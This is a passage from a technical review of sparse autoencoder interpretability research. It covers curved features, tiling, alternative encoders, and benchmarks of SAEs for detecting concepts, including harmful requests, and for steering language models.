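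Another of their experiments suggests that the encoder contributes little to the unpredictable part of the error. They kept the dictionaries but replaced the one-pass encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds up a sparse code in several steps. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the unpredictable part hardly changed. Imprecise atoms, the limit on how many atoms can be active, and nonlinear features all remain possible causes.

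Engels and colleagues also devised a test of whether a vector looks like a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular atoms. If the atoms are exactly perpendicular and have length one, the squared length of $x$ is $\sum_i f_i^2$. The dot product of $x$ with the vector $\sum_i s_id_i$ is $\sum_i s_if_i$. The two sums are equal when every feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$, so the dot product predicts the squared length exactly. If the strengths vary, the prediction is only approximate. For real activations it was almost perfect, which they found reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. The unpredictable part of the error scored lower on this test than the predictable part, so it probably contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could learn.

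A high score is evidence that contributions add up, but it does not show that each feature has only one dimension. Suppose each weekday adds a point on a unit circle plus a fixed vector $c$ perpendicular to the circle. The squared length is then $\lVert c\rVert^2+1$ whenever a weekday is present, and a read along $c$ predicts it exactly. Without $c$, the circle would lower the score, because any linear read would average to zero around the circle while the squared length would still be the same for every weekday.

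The unpredictable error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations with SAE reconstructions, the model became worse at predicting the next word. Adding back either part of the error reversed some of this decline, roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

### Covering a circle with atoms

Circles are the best-known features that a single atom cannot represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and other colleagues reported that Mistral and Llama language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, with Sunday next to Monday and December next to January.

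How badly a linear dictionary does on a circle depends on how many atoms can be active at once. Assume that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, so their variance is 1, and that a dictionary has $N$ evenly spaced atoms of which only one can be active. For a point at an angle $\delta$ from the nearest atom, the best coefficient is $\cos\delta$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. Averaging over all points gives

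$$\text{variance unexplained}=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right)$$

Seven atoms leave 6.4% of the variance unexplained, and 20 leave 0.8%. The formula applies when activations also fall between the days, as in a model that places Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday. If all the activations sat at exactly seven points, one for each day, seven atoms would reconstruct them perfectly.

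If two atoms can be active at once, a dictionary of three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart reconstructs every point on the circle exactly. Each point is a non-negative combination of the two atoms nearest to it. For the point halfway between two atoms, for example, both coefficients are 1. If coefficients can be negative, two perpendicular atoms are enough.

| Dictionary | Active at once | Variance unexplained | Average sum of absolute coefficients |
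|---|---|---|---|
| 7 evenly spaced atoms | 1 | 6.4% | 0.97 |
| 20 evenly spaced atoms | 1 | 0.8% | 1.00 |
| 3 atoms at 120 degrees | 2 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 2 perpendicular atoms, either sign | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |

The last column shows why training may not find the small, exact dictionaries. With these codes, 20 atoms score better than three on the sparse coding objective when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.006. Even a mild penalty therefore favours tiling, which means covering the circle with many atoms, each active on one stretch of it. Only competition for atoms discourages tiling, since the 17 extra atoms could have represented 17 other features.

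Tiling also does not determine the positions of the atoms. Rotating all seven atoms by 20 degrees gives the same average error, so two training runs can produce different atoms without either being wrong.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, examined how SAEs handle curved features in general. They use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the values of one feature lie. To find manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, they filled sentence templates such as "They are {age} years old." with a range of values and looked at the main directions in which the activations varied. Days formed a circle, years a helix and colours a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface.

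The shapes affected the model's answers. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation in small steps from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of those answers shifted smoothly. But the shapes appear more cleanly in templates than they would in ordinary text, because templates vary one thing and hold the rest of the sentence fixed.

To analyse the problem, Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is an additive mixture of manifolds:

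$$x=\sum_{i\in S}m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of features present in the input, and $m_i$ is a point on the manifold $\mathcal M_i$ of feature $i$. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k_i$ dimensions, two for a circle and three for a helix. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the dictionary equation. The model still assumes that contributions add, which Olah considered the important assumption, but it allows a feature to have more than one dimension. It serves as a case that can be analysed exactly, without a claim that networks satisfy it.

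An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of at most $k$ atoms can reconstruct every point on it to within a small error. For a circle, this means using the same two atoms all the way round while their coefficients change. The subspace recovery theorem gives conditions for capture. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute inner product between any two atoms in the dictionary. If some $k$ atoms span the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and

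$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

then an ideal sparse search captures the manifold with an error of the same order as the reconstruction error. The limit on $\mu$ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. When atoms overlap less than this, the search has no reason to use an atom from outside the group.

The theorem supports real SAEs less than it may appear to. It assumes the dictionary contains the right $k$ atoms, but the penalty often favours other atoms. It also lets the search use negative coefficients, which most SAEs do not allow. With non-negative coefficients, a circle centred on zero needs at least three atoms, and three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart have inner products of $-0.5$, which is outside the theorem's limit. Seven evenly spaced atoms also violate the limit, because neighbouring atoms have an inner product of 0.62.

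If a manifold receives more atoms than it needs, the SAE can tile it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In shattering, the atoms divide the manifold into separate patches, so moving along it switches one atom off and the next on. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point and the active groups overlap heavily, but no group of $k$ atoms accounts for the whole shape. Both can achieve a low reconstruction error.

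They first looked for these regimes in artificial data with known manifolds. They built 48 manifolds from eight families, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms that could use between 3 and 25 of them at a time. To measure capture, they chose $k_i$ atoms for each manifold, switched off the rest and compared the partial reconstruction with the manifold's true contribution.

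The SAE captured the manifolds best when it could use about four atoms. With fewer, atoms served several unrelated manifolds. With many more, redundant atoms became active and diluted the manifolds. Spanning four of these manifolds takes about ten atoms on average, so the best setting was a compromise that cannot have captured everything. In a real network, the best setting is hard to find because nobody knows how many features are present or how many dimensions they have.

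Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. The standard type penalises the sum of the coefficients. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, and BatchTopK does this across a whole batch, so some activations can use more atoms than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary learns to reconstruct the activation on its own. The main analysis used SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

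None of the SAE types achieved compact capture. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms allowed for a manifold exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, and then levelled off. Individual atoms were active only in particular regions of a manifold, and these regions overlapped. On the helix of years, most SAEs had some atoms whose activity depended on the last digit, so they became active every ten years, and others whose activity depended on the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

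In a comparison of different SAEs, the atoms matched poorly, but the codes for points on a given manifold had very similar geometry. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because codes that reconstruct the same circle must contain the information needed to draw it. The result supports the claim that a dictionary summarises the activations, since the codes preserve their curved shape. It gives less support to the claim that each atom is one of the network's variables. Someone who inspects an atom for years ending in 7 learns something true about the text, but not that the years form a helix.

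Tiling can still be useful. A Tuesday atom is more useful for finding texts about Tuesday than two coordinates of a circle. Tiling also occurs in vision. As Bhalla and colleagues note, V1 cells with different preferred orientations together cover all the angles an edge can have. The atoms that Olshausen and Field learned from photographs tile orientation and position in the same way. To learn which variables a network has from a tiled dictionary, however, someone must also work out which atoms belong together.

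### Putting the pieces back together

Comparing the directions of atoms is an obvious way to group them, but it can fail. Two atoms that span a circle may be perpendicular, and so may two atoms that tile distant parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group atoms by when they are active. They reduce each coefficient to $s_i=1$ if the atom is active and $s_i=-1$ if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

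$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_ih_is_i\Bigr)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active, and $J_{ij}$ for the direct connection between two atoms. With only two atoms, the coupling is

$$J=\frac14\ln\frac{p_{\text{both}}\;p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{first only}}\;p_{\text{second only}}}$$

Suppose each of two atoms is active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both are active on 1% of tokens, and $J=0$. If they are active together on 8%, as two atoms that jointly span a circle might be, $J$ is about 1.3. If they are active together on only 0.1%, as two patches of a tiled circle might be, $J$ is about $-0.6$. A strongly positive or strongly negative coupling is a reason to group them.

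With many atoms, the model can also separate direct connections from indirect ones. For example, atoms for rain and wind may often be active together only because both accompany an atom for weather reports. In the model, their couplings with the weather atom can account for this, so the coupling between rain and wind can be near zero. An algorithm then groups strongly coupled atoms, and the researchers check whether each group's codes lie close to a low-dimensional shape.

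The groups matched the true manifolds in the artificial data, even when the SAE had not captured them. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, for the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The researchers compared five ways to measure whether atoms belong together. Ising couplings and how often atoms were active together separated the manifolds most clearly, while the similarity of the atoms' directions failed to separate them. But this comparison used only three manifolds and three atoms from each, which the researchers had already selected with the help of labels.

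Bhalla and colleagues call the regrouping a workaround, because many atoms respond to more than one thing, which blurs the couplings. The regrouping is also an extra nonlinear analysis of the codes, so using it to find a circle involves more than reading a list of atoms.

### Changing how the code is found

Some researchers have instead changed the SAE. Costa, Fel and colleagues, in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), kept the linear decoder but replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm. The encoder works as follows, with atoms of length one:

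1. Subtract a fixed offset from the activation and call the result the residual $r$.
2. Compute the inner product of $r$ with every atom and select the atom $d$ with the largest one.
3. Add this inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract $(d\cdot r)\,d$ from the residual.
4. Repeat the last two steps a chosen number of times.

Each subtraction leaves a residual perpendicular to the atom just selected, and its squared length becomes

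$$\lVert r_{\text{new}}\rVert^2=\lVert r\rVert^2-(d\cdot r)^2$$

The error therefore never increases, and a user can add steps after training until the error is low enough. A TopK SAE has no such guarantee, and Costa and colleagues found that its error could rise when they let it use more atoms than it had used in training.

Selecting atoms in sequence can help when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose "animal" has the atom $(1,0,0)$, and two kinds of animal, "dog" and "wolf", have the atoms $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0.6,0.8)$. A text about a wolf has the activation $(2,0.6,0.8)$, which is twice "animal" plus "wolf". An encoder that took the inner product with each atom would give 2 for "animal", 0.6 for "dog" and 1 for "wolf". Matching pursuit first selects "animal" and removes it, then selects "wolf", which leaves nothing for "dog". The selection at each step depends on what earlier steps removed,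 so the code is a nonlinear function of the activation even though each step uses only inner products.

Costa and colleagues tested this on an artificial tree of 20 features with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Parents were perpendicular to children, while siblings could overlap. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged the children's atoms with those of their parents. As with the diagonal atom, this happens because using one atom for "animal and dog" is sparser than using two separate ones. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children apart but made siblings point away from each other. The matching pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of relation when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but did worse when they overlapped strongly.

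The matching pursuit SAE also reconstructed activations from four vision models more accurately than the other SAEs did with the same number of active atoms. In CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, standard SAEs produced mostly atoms that were active for images alone or for text alone. The matching pursuit SAE produced many more atoms that were active for both. Costa and colleagues suggest that their method may be finding some of the features that make up the unpredictable error, but they call the evidence indirect.

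This suggestion is compatible with the disappointing result for gradient pursuit on the Gemma SAEs, because that experiment used a fixed dictionary, while a matching pursuit SAE learns a dictionary suited to its own encoder. A more direct test would compare the unpredictable error of the two kinds of SAE on the same activations. If the error were lower with matching pursuit, some features would be linearly stored but not linearly readable, which Garg and colleagues showed is possible.

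Matching pursuit does not solve the problem of the circle. For a point halfway between two of the three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart, the first step selects one of the two with a coefficient of 0.5, although its coefficient in the exact code is 1. After the second step, 19% of the squared length is still missing, while the best code with two active atoms has no error. As Costa and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm is greedy, so it can make a choice that later steps cannot fully correct.

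Grouping atoms during training addresses circles more directly. Suppose two perpendicular atoms form a group, and the penalty is the length of their coefficient vector, $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}$, instead of $|a_1|+|a_2|$. If the coefficients can be positive or negative, the pair reconstructs every point on a unit circle exactly, always with a penalty of 1. Tiling the circle with more atoms therefore no longer reduces the penalty meaningfully. However, someone must choose the group sizes beforehand, just as Hyvärinen and colleagues had to decide which image coefficients should vary together.

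A bilinear autoencoder multiplies linear reads of the activation $x$ together, as in $(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$, so a single coefficient can describe a curve. For instance, the sum $(d_1\cdot x)^2+(d_2\cdot x)^2$ is constant around a circle in the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$, so it indicates that the circular feature is present whatever its value. The standard model of a complex cell in V1 uses the same sum. Bhalla and colleagues cite Dooms and Gauderis, who used bilinear autoencoders to look for manifolds. The drawback is that doubling $x$ multiplies these coefficients by four, whereas it doubles each linear read.

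### Visual concepts in fragments

Vision transformers divide an image into a grid of patches and compute one activation for each. An SAE encodes these activations separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) found that the atoms often break up what a person would see as one thing. An atom for grass may be active on most of a lawn but leave gaps where other atoms are active instead.

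They trace this to the same independence assumption that failed for photographs, now applied to neighbouring patches. The SAE objective adds up the errors and penalties of individual patches, so shuffling an image's patches, along with their activations and codes, would not change the total. The objective therefore doesn't favour an atom that covers a connected region over one that covers the same number of scattered patches. Yet the activations of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, are far from independent. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image.

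Mencattini and colleagues built an alternative, Spatial-SAE, that splits each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches without looking at the patch itself, and then uses the local part to explain whatever is left. For the smooth codes $s_i$, training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}w_{ij}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2$$

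where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between two patches. An abrupt change in the smooth code is therefore costly. A similar term encourages the local codes of neighbours to differ. The reconstruction is still a weighted sum of atoms.

On artificial data with known features, Spatial-SAE identified which features were present more accurately than the matching standard SAE in an average of 96% of comparisons across four SAE types. For three of the types, its reconstruction was worse in every comparison. Identification and reconstruction both improved only with JumpReLU. The data generator did not follow the model's assumptions exactly, but it combined smooth regions with local details, which is the structure Spatial-SAE is designed to find.

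For DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues used photographs in which people had labelled every region. For each labelled class, they found the atom that detected it best and compared its score with that of a linear probe. With TopK, the best atoms reached 57.5% of the probe's score in a standard SAE and 65.4% in Spatial-SAE. Spatial-SAE's codes also followed the boundaries of labelled regions more closely, and a language model that was not told which SAE it was judging rated its atoms as more consistent in meaning. These measures suit a method biased towards connected regions, because the labels are connected regions.

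Mencattini and colleagues argue that SAEs should not be judged mainly by reconstruction. With a fixed number of active atoms, mixing pieces of several concepts in one atom can lower the error, so the most accurate dictionary may be harder to interpret. Their own method gives up accuracy to make the atoms easier to interpret. Compared with the standard SAE, it explained 0.11 less of the variance in patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 less in those that change from one patch to the next. They consider these fine patterns less important because most labelled concepts extend over many patches. But fine patterns also include small objects and the borders between surfaces, so the loss may be acceptable for finding which regions contain grass but not for studying how the network finds the edge of the lawn.

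## Testing practical use: detecting concepts and steering models

A dictionary with low reconstruction error is not necessarily useful, so researchers have tested SAEs on two practical tasks. In detection, they use a model's activations to decide whether a text has some property, such as asking for help with a crime. In steering, they change the activations so that the model brings a chosen concept into its answer.

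Each task raises two separate questions. The first is whether a single linear direction is enough. To test this, researchers must compare a direction trained with labels to methods that aren't limited to one direction, such as a nonlinear classifier or a prompt. The second is whether a dictionary learned without labels contains a suitable direction. To test that, they should compare the SAE's atoms to a direction trained with labels at the same layer.

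The answers can differ even when the dictionary is good. Suppose a linear probe reads the activation $x$ with weights $w$. Since $x=Da+c+e$, where $c$ is the decoder's fixed offset and $e$ is the error,

$$w\cdot x=\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,a_i+w\cdot c+w\cdot e$$

The output of every linear probe is therefore a weighted sum of the code, plus a constant and a term from the reconstruction error. A probe that uses only a few atoms leaves out the error term and most of the terms in the sum. If a concept is spread evenly over 200 atoms, a probe limited to 16 of them will miss most of it, even if the reconstruction is perfect.

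### Detecting concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions. Some questions were simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others were hard, such as whether a headline had made the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. For the SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 atoms whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those coefficients into a probability.

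The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations, logistic regression on their principal components, and three nonlinear classifiers. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result will make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing a method for each dataset on validation data and then scoring it on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

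They had expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful atoms should have less opportunity to fit noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, flipped up to half of the labels, and changed the kind of text between training and testing. On average, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression in all four conditions.

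Only the comparison with logistic regression isolates the effect of the dictionary, since both methods use labels and differ solely in whether their input is the activation or the code. In one failure, an atom for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French. The atom was completely inactive on the French phrase, so it represented something narrower than the concept.

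The choice of layer may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every dataset because the baselines did best there. A concept that has no atom of its own at layer 20 might have one at another layer. A poor choice of layer would also reduce the performance of a probe limited to a few atoms more than that of a probe that can use the whole activation.

They also looked into an earlier report from Anthropic of a small advantage for SAE probes. That work had used each atom's highest coefficient anywhere in the text, instead of its coefficient at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baselines access to the whole text as well, with a probe of the form

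$$\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(q\cdot x_t)\,(v\cdot x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is the vector that detects the concept, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. The softmax turns the scores $q\cdot x_t$ into positive weights that add up to one. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% against this stronger set of baselines, which means that much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

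### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied one safety task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. They wanted to know which probes would still work on kinds of request absent from the training data. They expected a probe using a few SAE atoms to do well, because it should capture the important concepts and ignore accidental cues.

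Their training set contained about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests. They disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They made other requests innocuous by adding an instruction, such as one asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used requests from different collections, with different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions.

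A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on new examples of familiar kinds of requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds. The best single SAE atom did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Probes with five or more atoms were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of requests but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted the opposite.

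Part of the loss came from the reconstruction error. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

A linear direction was clearly sufficient for this task, and the dictionary did not provide an equally good one using only a few atoms. But harmful intent may not be a single variable in the model. Smith and colleagues note that the probe may combine many concepts.

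Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in a published exchange with the team that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that it should not be treated as a test of SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary, he said, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The equation for $w\cdot x$ supports his argument, because a perfect dictionary guarantees only that a probe using all the atoms can match any linear probe. A team member replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result, negative results from other groups and known defects of SAEs.

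### Steering with one direction

Steering usually means replacing $x$ with $x+\alpha v$, where $v$ is the chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model stops following instructions or writes nonsense. A fair test must therefore score the whole answer. It must also compare steering with asking for the same behavior in the prompt.

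In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE atoms, so every concept was supposed to have an atom. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them. Another language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and scored the answers to the other half.

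| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE atom chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE atom chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA changes a model's behaviour by training small additions to its weight matrices. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

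Many of the SAE's detection errors seem to have come from choosing the wrong atom. Using labelled examples instead of descriptions to choose atoms raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which often concern particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The detection task was also easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE atoms. The earlier atoms for "cat", $(1,0)$, and "happy", $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, show how this can happen. The vector that read "cat" cleanly was

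$$(1,-1)=2\,(1,0)-\sqrt2\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}$$

so adding this read vector to an activation puts in two units of "cat" and takes out 1.41 units of "happy". A probe's poor steering therefore does not show that the concept lacks a direction that steers well.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence of what one direction can do. Their method, ReFT-r1, learns a direction from labelled examples and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer the model. In the earlier layer of the smaller model, it scored 0.633 on steering, almost the same as LoRA's 0.637. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 at most 0.63. A single direction can therefore steer about as well as one kind of fine-tuning in some layers, but much less well than a prompt. The SAE atoms scored far below the best trained direction.

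### Choosing and labelling atoms differently

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They used the tags people attach to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum, instead of machine-written descriptions. They matched an atom to a tag if the atom was active on a large enough share of tokens in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They then discarded rare tags, as well as atoms that scored low on a measure of influence over the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum.

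With these atoms, steering on several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but still below prompting. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random atoms, using their Neuronpedia descriptions. The scores were close to the original ones, so the improvement did not come simply from running the benchmark differently.

Better labels explain only part of the improvement. The selected atoms steered better than random atoms even when both kept their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so the procedure also found atoms that were easier to steer with. Filtering by influence on the output helped only a little, and using sparser SAEs made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each atom. They believed that AxBench had used one strength throughout, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it for each concept in AxBench.

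The comparison with LoRA is indirect because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts and from different layers. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler concepts than on the old ones, and LoRA might have done so too. Jørgensen and Hansen also didn't train ReFT-r1 or compute a difference in means for the new concepts. A fair comparison would run all the methods on the same tags at the same layers.

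It would also have to start from concepts a user wants. Keeping the 50 best matches shows that some atoms in the dictionary steer well, but not how often the dictionary contains such an atom for a concept chosen beforehand. Curved features could be another cause of weak steering, but neither study tested this.

### Comparing SAEs with partly random ones

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features if atoms can score well without having learned them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, first on artificial data with known true features and then on language models.

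The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and were sparse sums of 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active ones, so a wrong choice of either number could not explain a failure. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one atom was above 0.8.

In one version, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found 3), while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

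In the other version, some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real networks. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is a demanding test. By the earlier formula, interference among 20 active features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{19/100}\approx0.44$, compared with about 0.26 if 160 features were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But TopK's success in the first version shows that the features were recoverable, so the difficulty of the data does not fully explain why the other three failed. Their failure is also consistent with the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, which requires an error close to the lowest possible one. These SAEs left at least 29% of the variance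 unexplained, while the true dictionary with ideal codes would have left none.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three partly random kinds of SAE alongside normal ones:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.
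- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and atoms.

Each had 73,728 atoms on Gemma 2 2B, or 131,072 on Llama 3 8B. One test measured how accurately the single best atom could identify a concept. Another tested editing, for instance by copying coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

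| SAE | Variance explained | Detection with one atom | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The interpretability test had one language model describe an atom and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With tens of thousands of atoms, some will match a concept by chance, which helps explain why even random encoders did fairly well at detection.

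Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their own significance tests often favour the trained SAEs. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, detected concepts significantly better in 21 and edited significantly better in 20, though the gaps were often small.

The soft-frozen SAE's atoms can also move well away from their random starting directions. An atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with that feature is $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the atom may have learned a good deal about the feature. Raising the required similarity to an atom's starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691, but detection and editing fell much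 less, to 0.637 and 0.681.

Some of the near-ties do not show that random atoms are as good as learned ones, because the editing test barely separates a trained SAE from a broken one. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

Other work casts doubt on the benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. This is probably because an atom active on a single word is easy to describe, and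 even a random network gives different words different activations.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not claim that SAEs in general have failed. Neither good scores on these tests nor near-ties with partly random SAEs are enough to establish whether atoms are the network's variables.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs argue that these comparisons miss their main use, which is to help researchers notice concepts they weren't looking for. A probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled. Using SAEs to discover concepts requires only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis.

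While preparing its test of harmful intent, the Google DeepMind team found that one of the SAE atoms that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences in format. The team was not sure it would have noticed the problem without the SAE, except by reading through the data. Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false cues.

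Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries and checked each against a baseline. In a dataset of human and machine-written texts, an atom active on punctuation separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82. This was a clue that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But an ordinary logistic regression, when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation and would have given the same clue.

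The second discovery concerned CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One atom seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it differed from the labels did look ungrammatical. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from the original labels in 25% of cases. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, so the discovery did not depend on the atom, but the atom was more accurate on the sentences where the vote and the original label differed.

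Marks saw the same pattern in his own work. In an auditing game, where investigators look for a hidden problem deliberately trained into a model, searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs. In another project, he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender when it predicted people's professions from their biographies. They switched off atoms that a person judged irrelevant, without using any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks became less confident that switching off atoms would succeed on harder cases, but still thought that few other techniques could remove an unwanted cue without data that isolates it. One commenter doubted that such data would often be lacking if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

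Bhalla and colleagues came closer to unaided discovery in 2026, when they found a group of atoms for scientific uncertainty that they had not expected. Clustering the activations, or having a language model read the same texts, might also have found the concept, so judging how much the SAE contributed would require testing those methods too.

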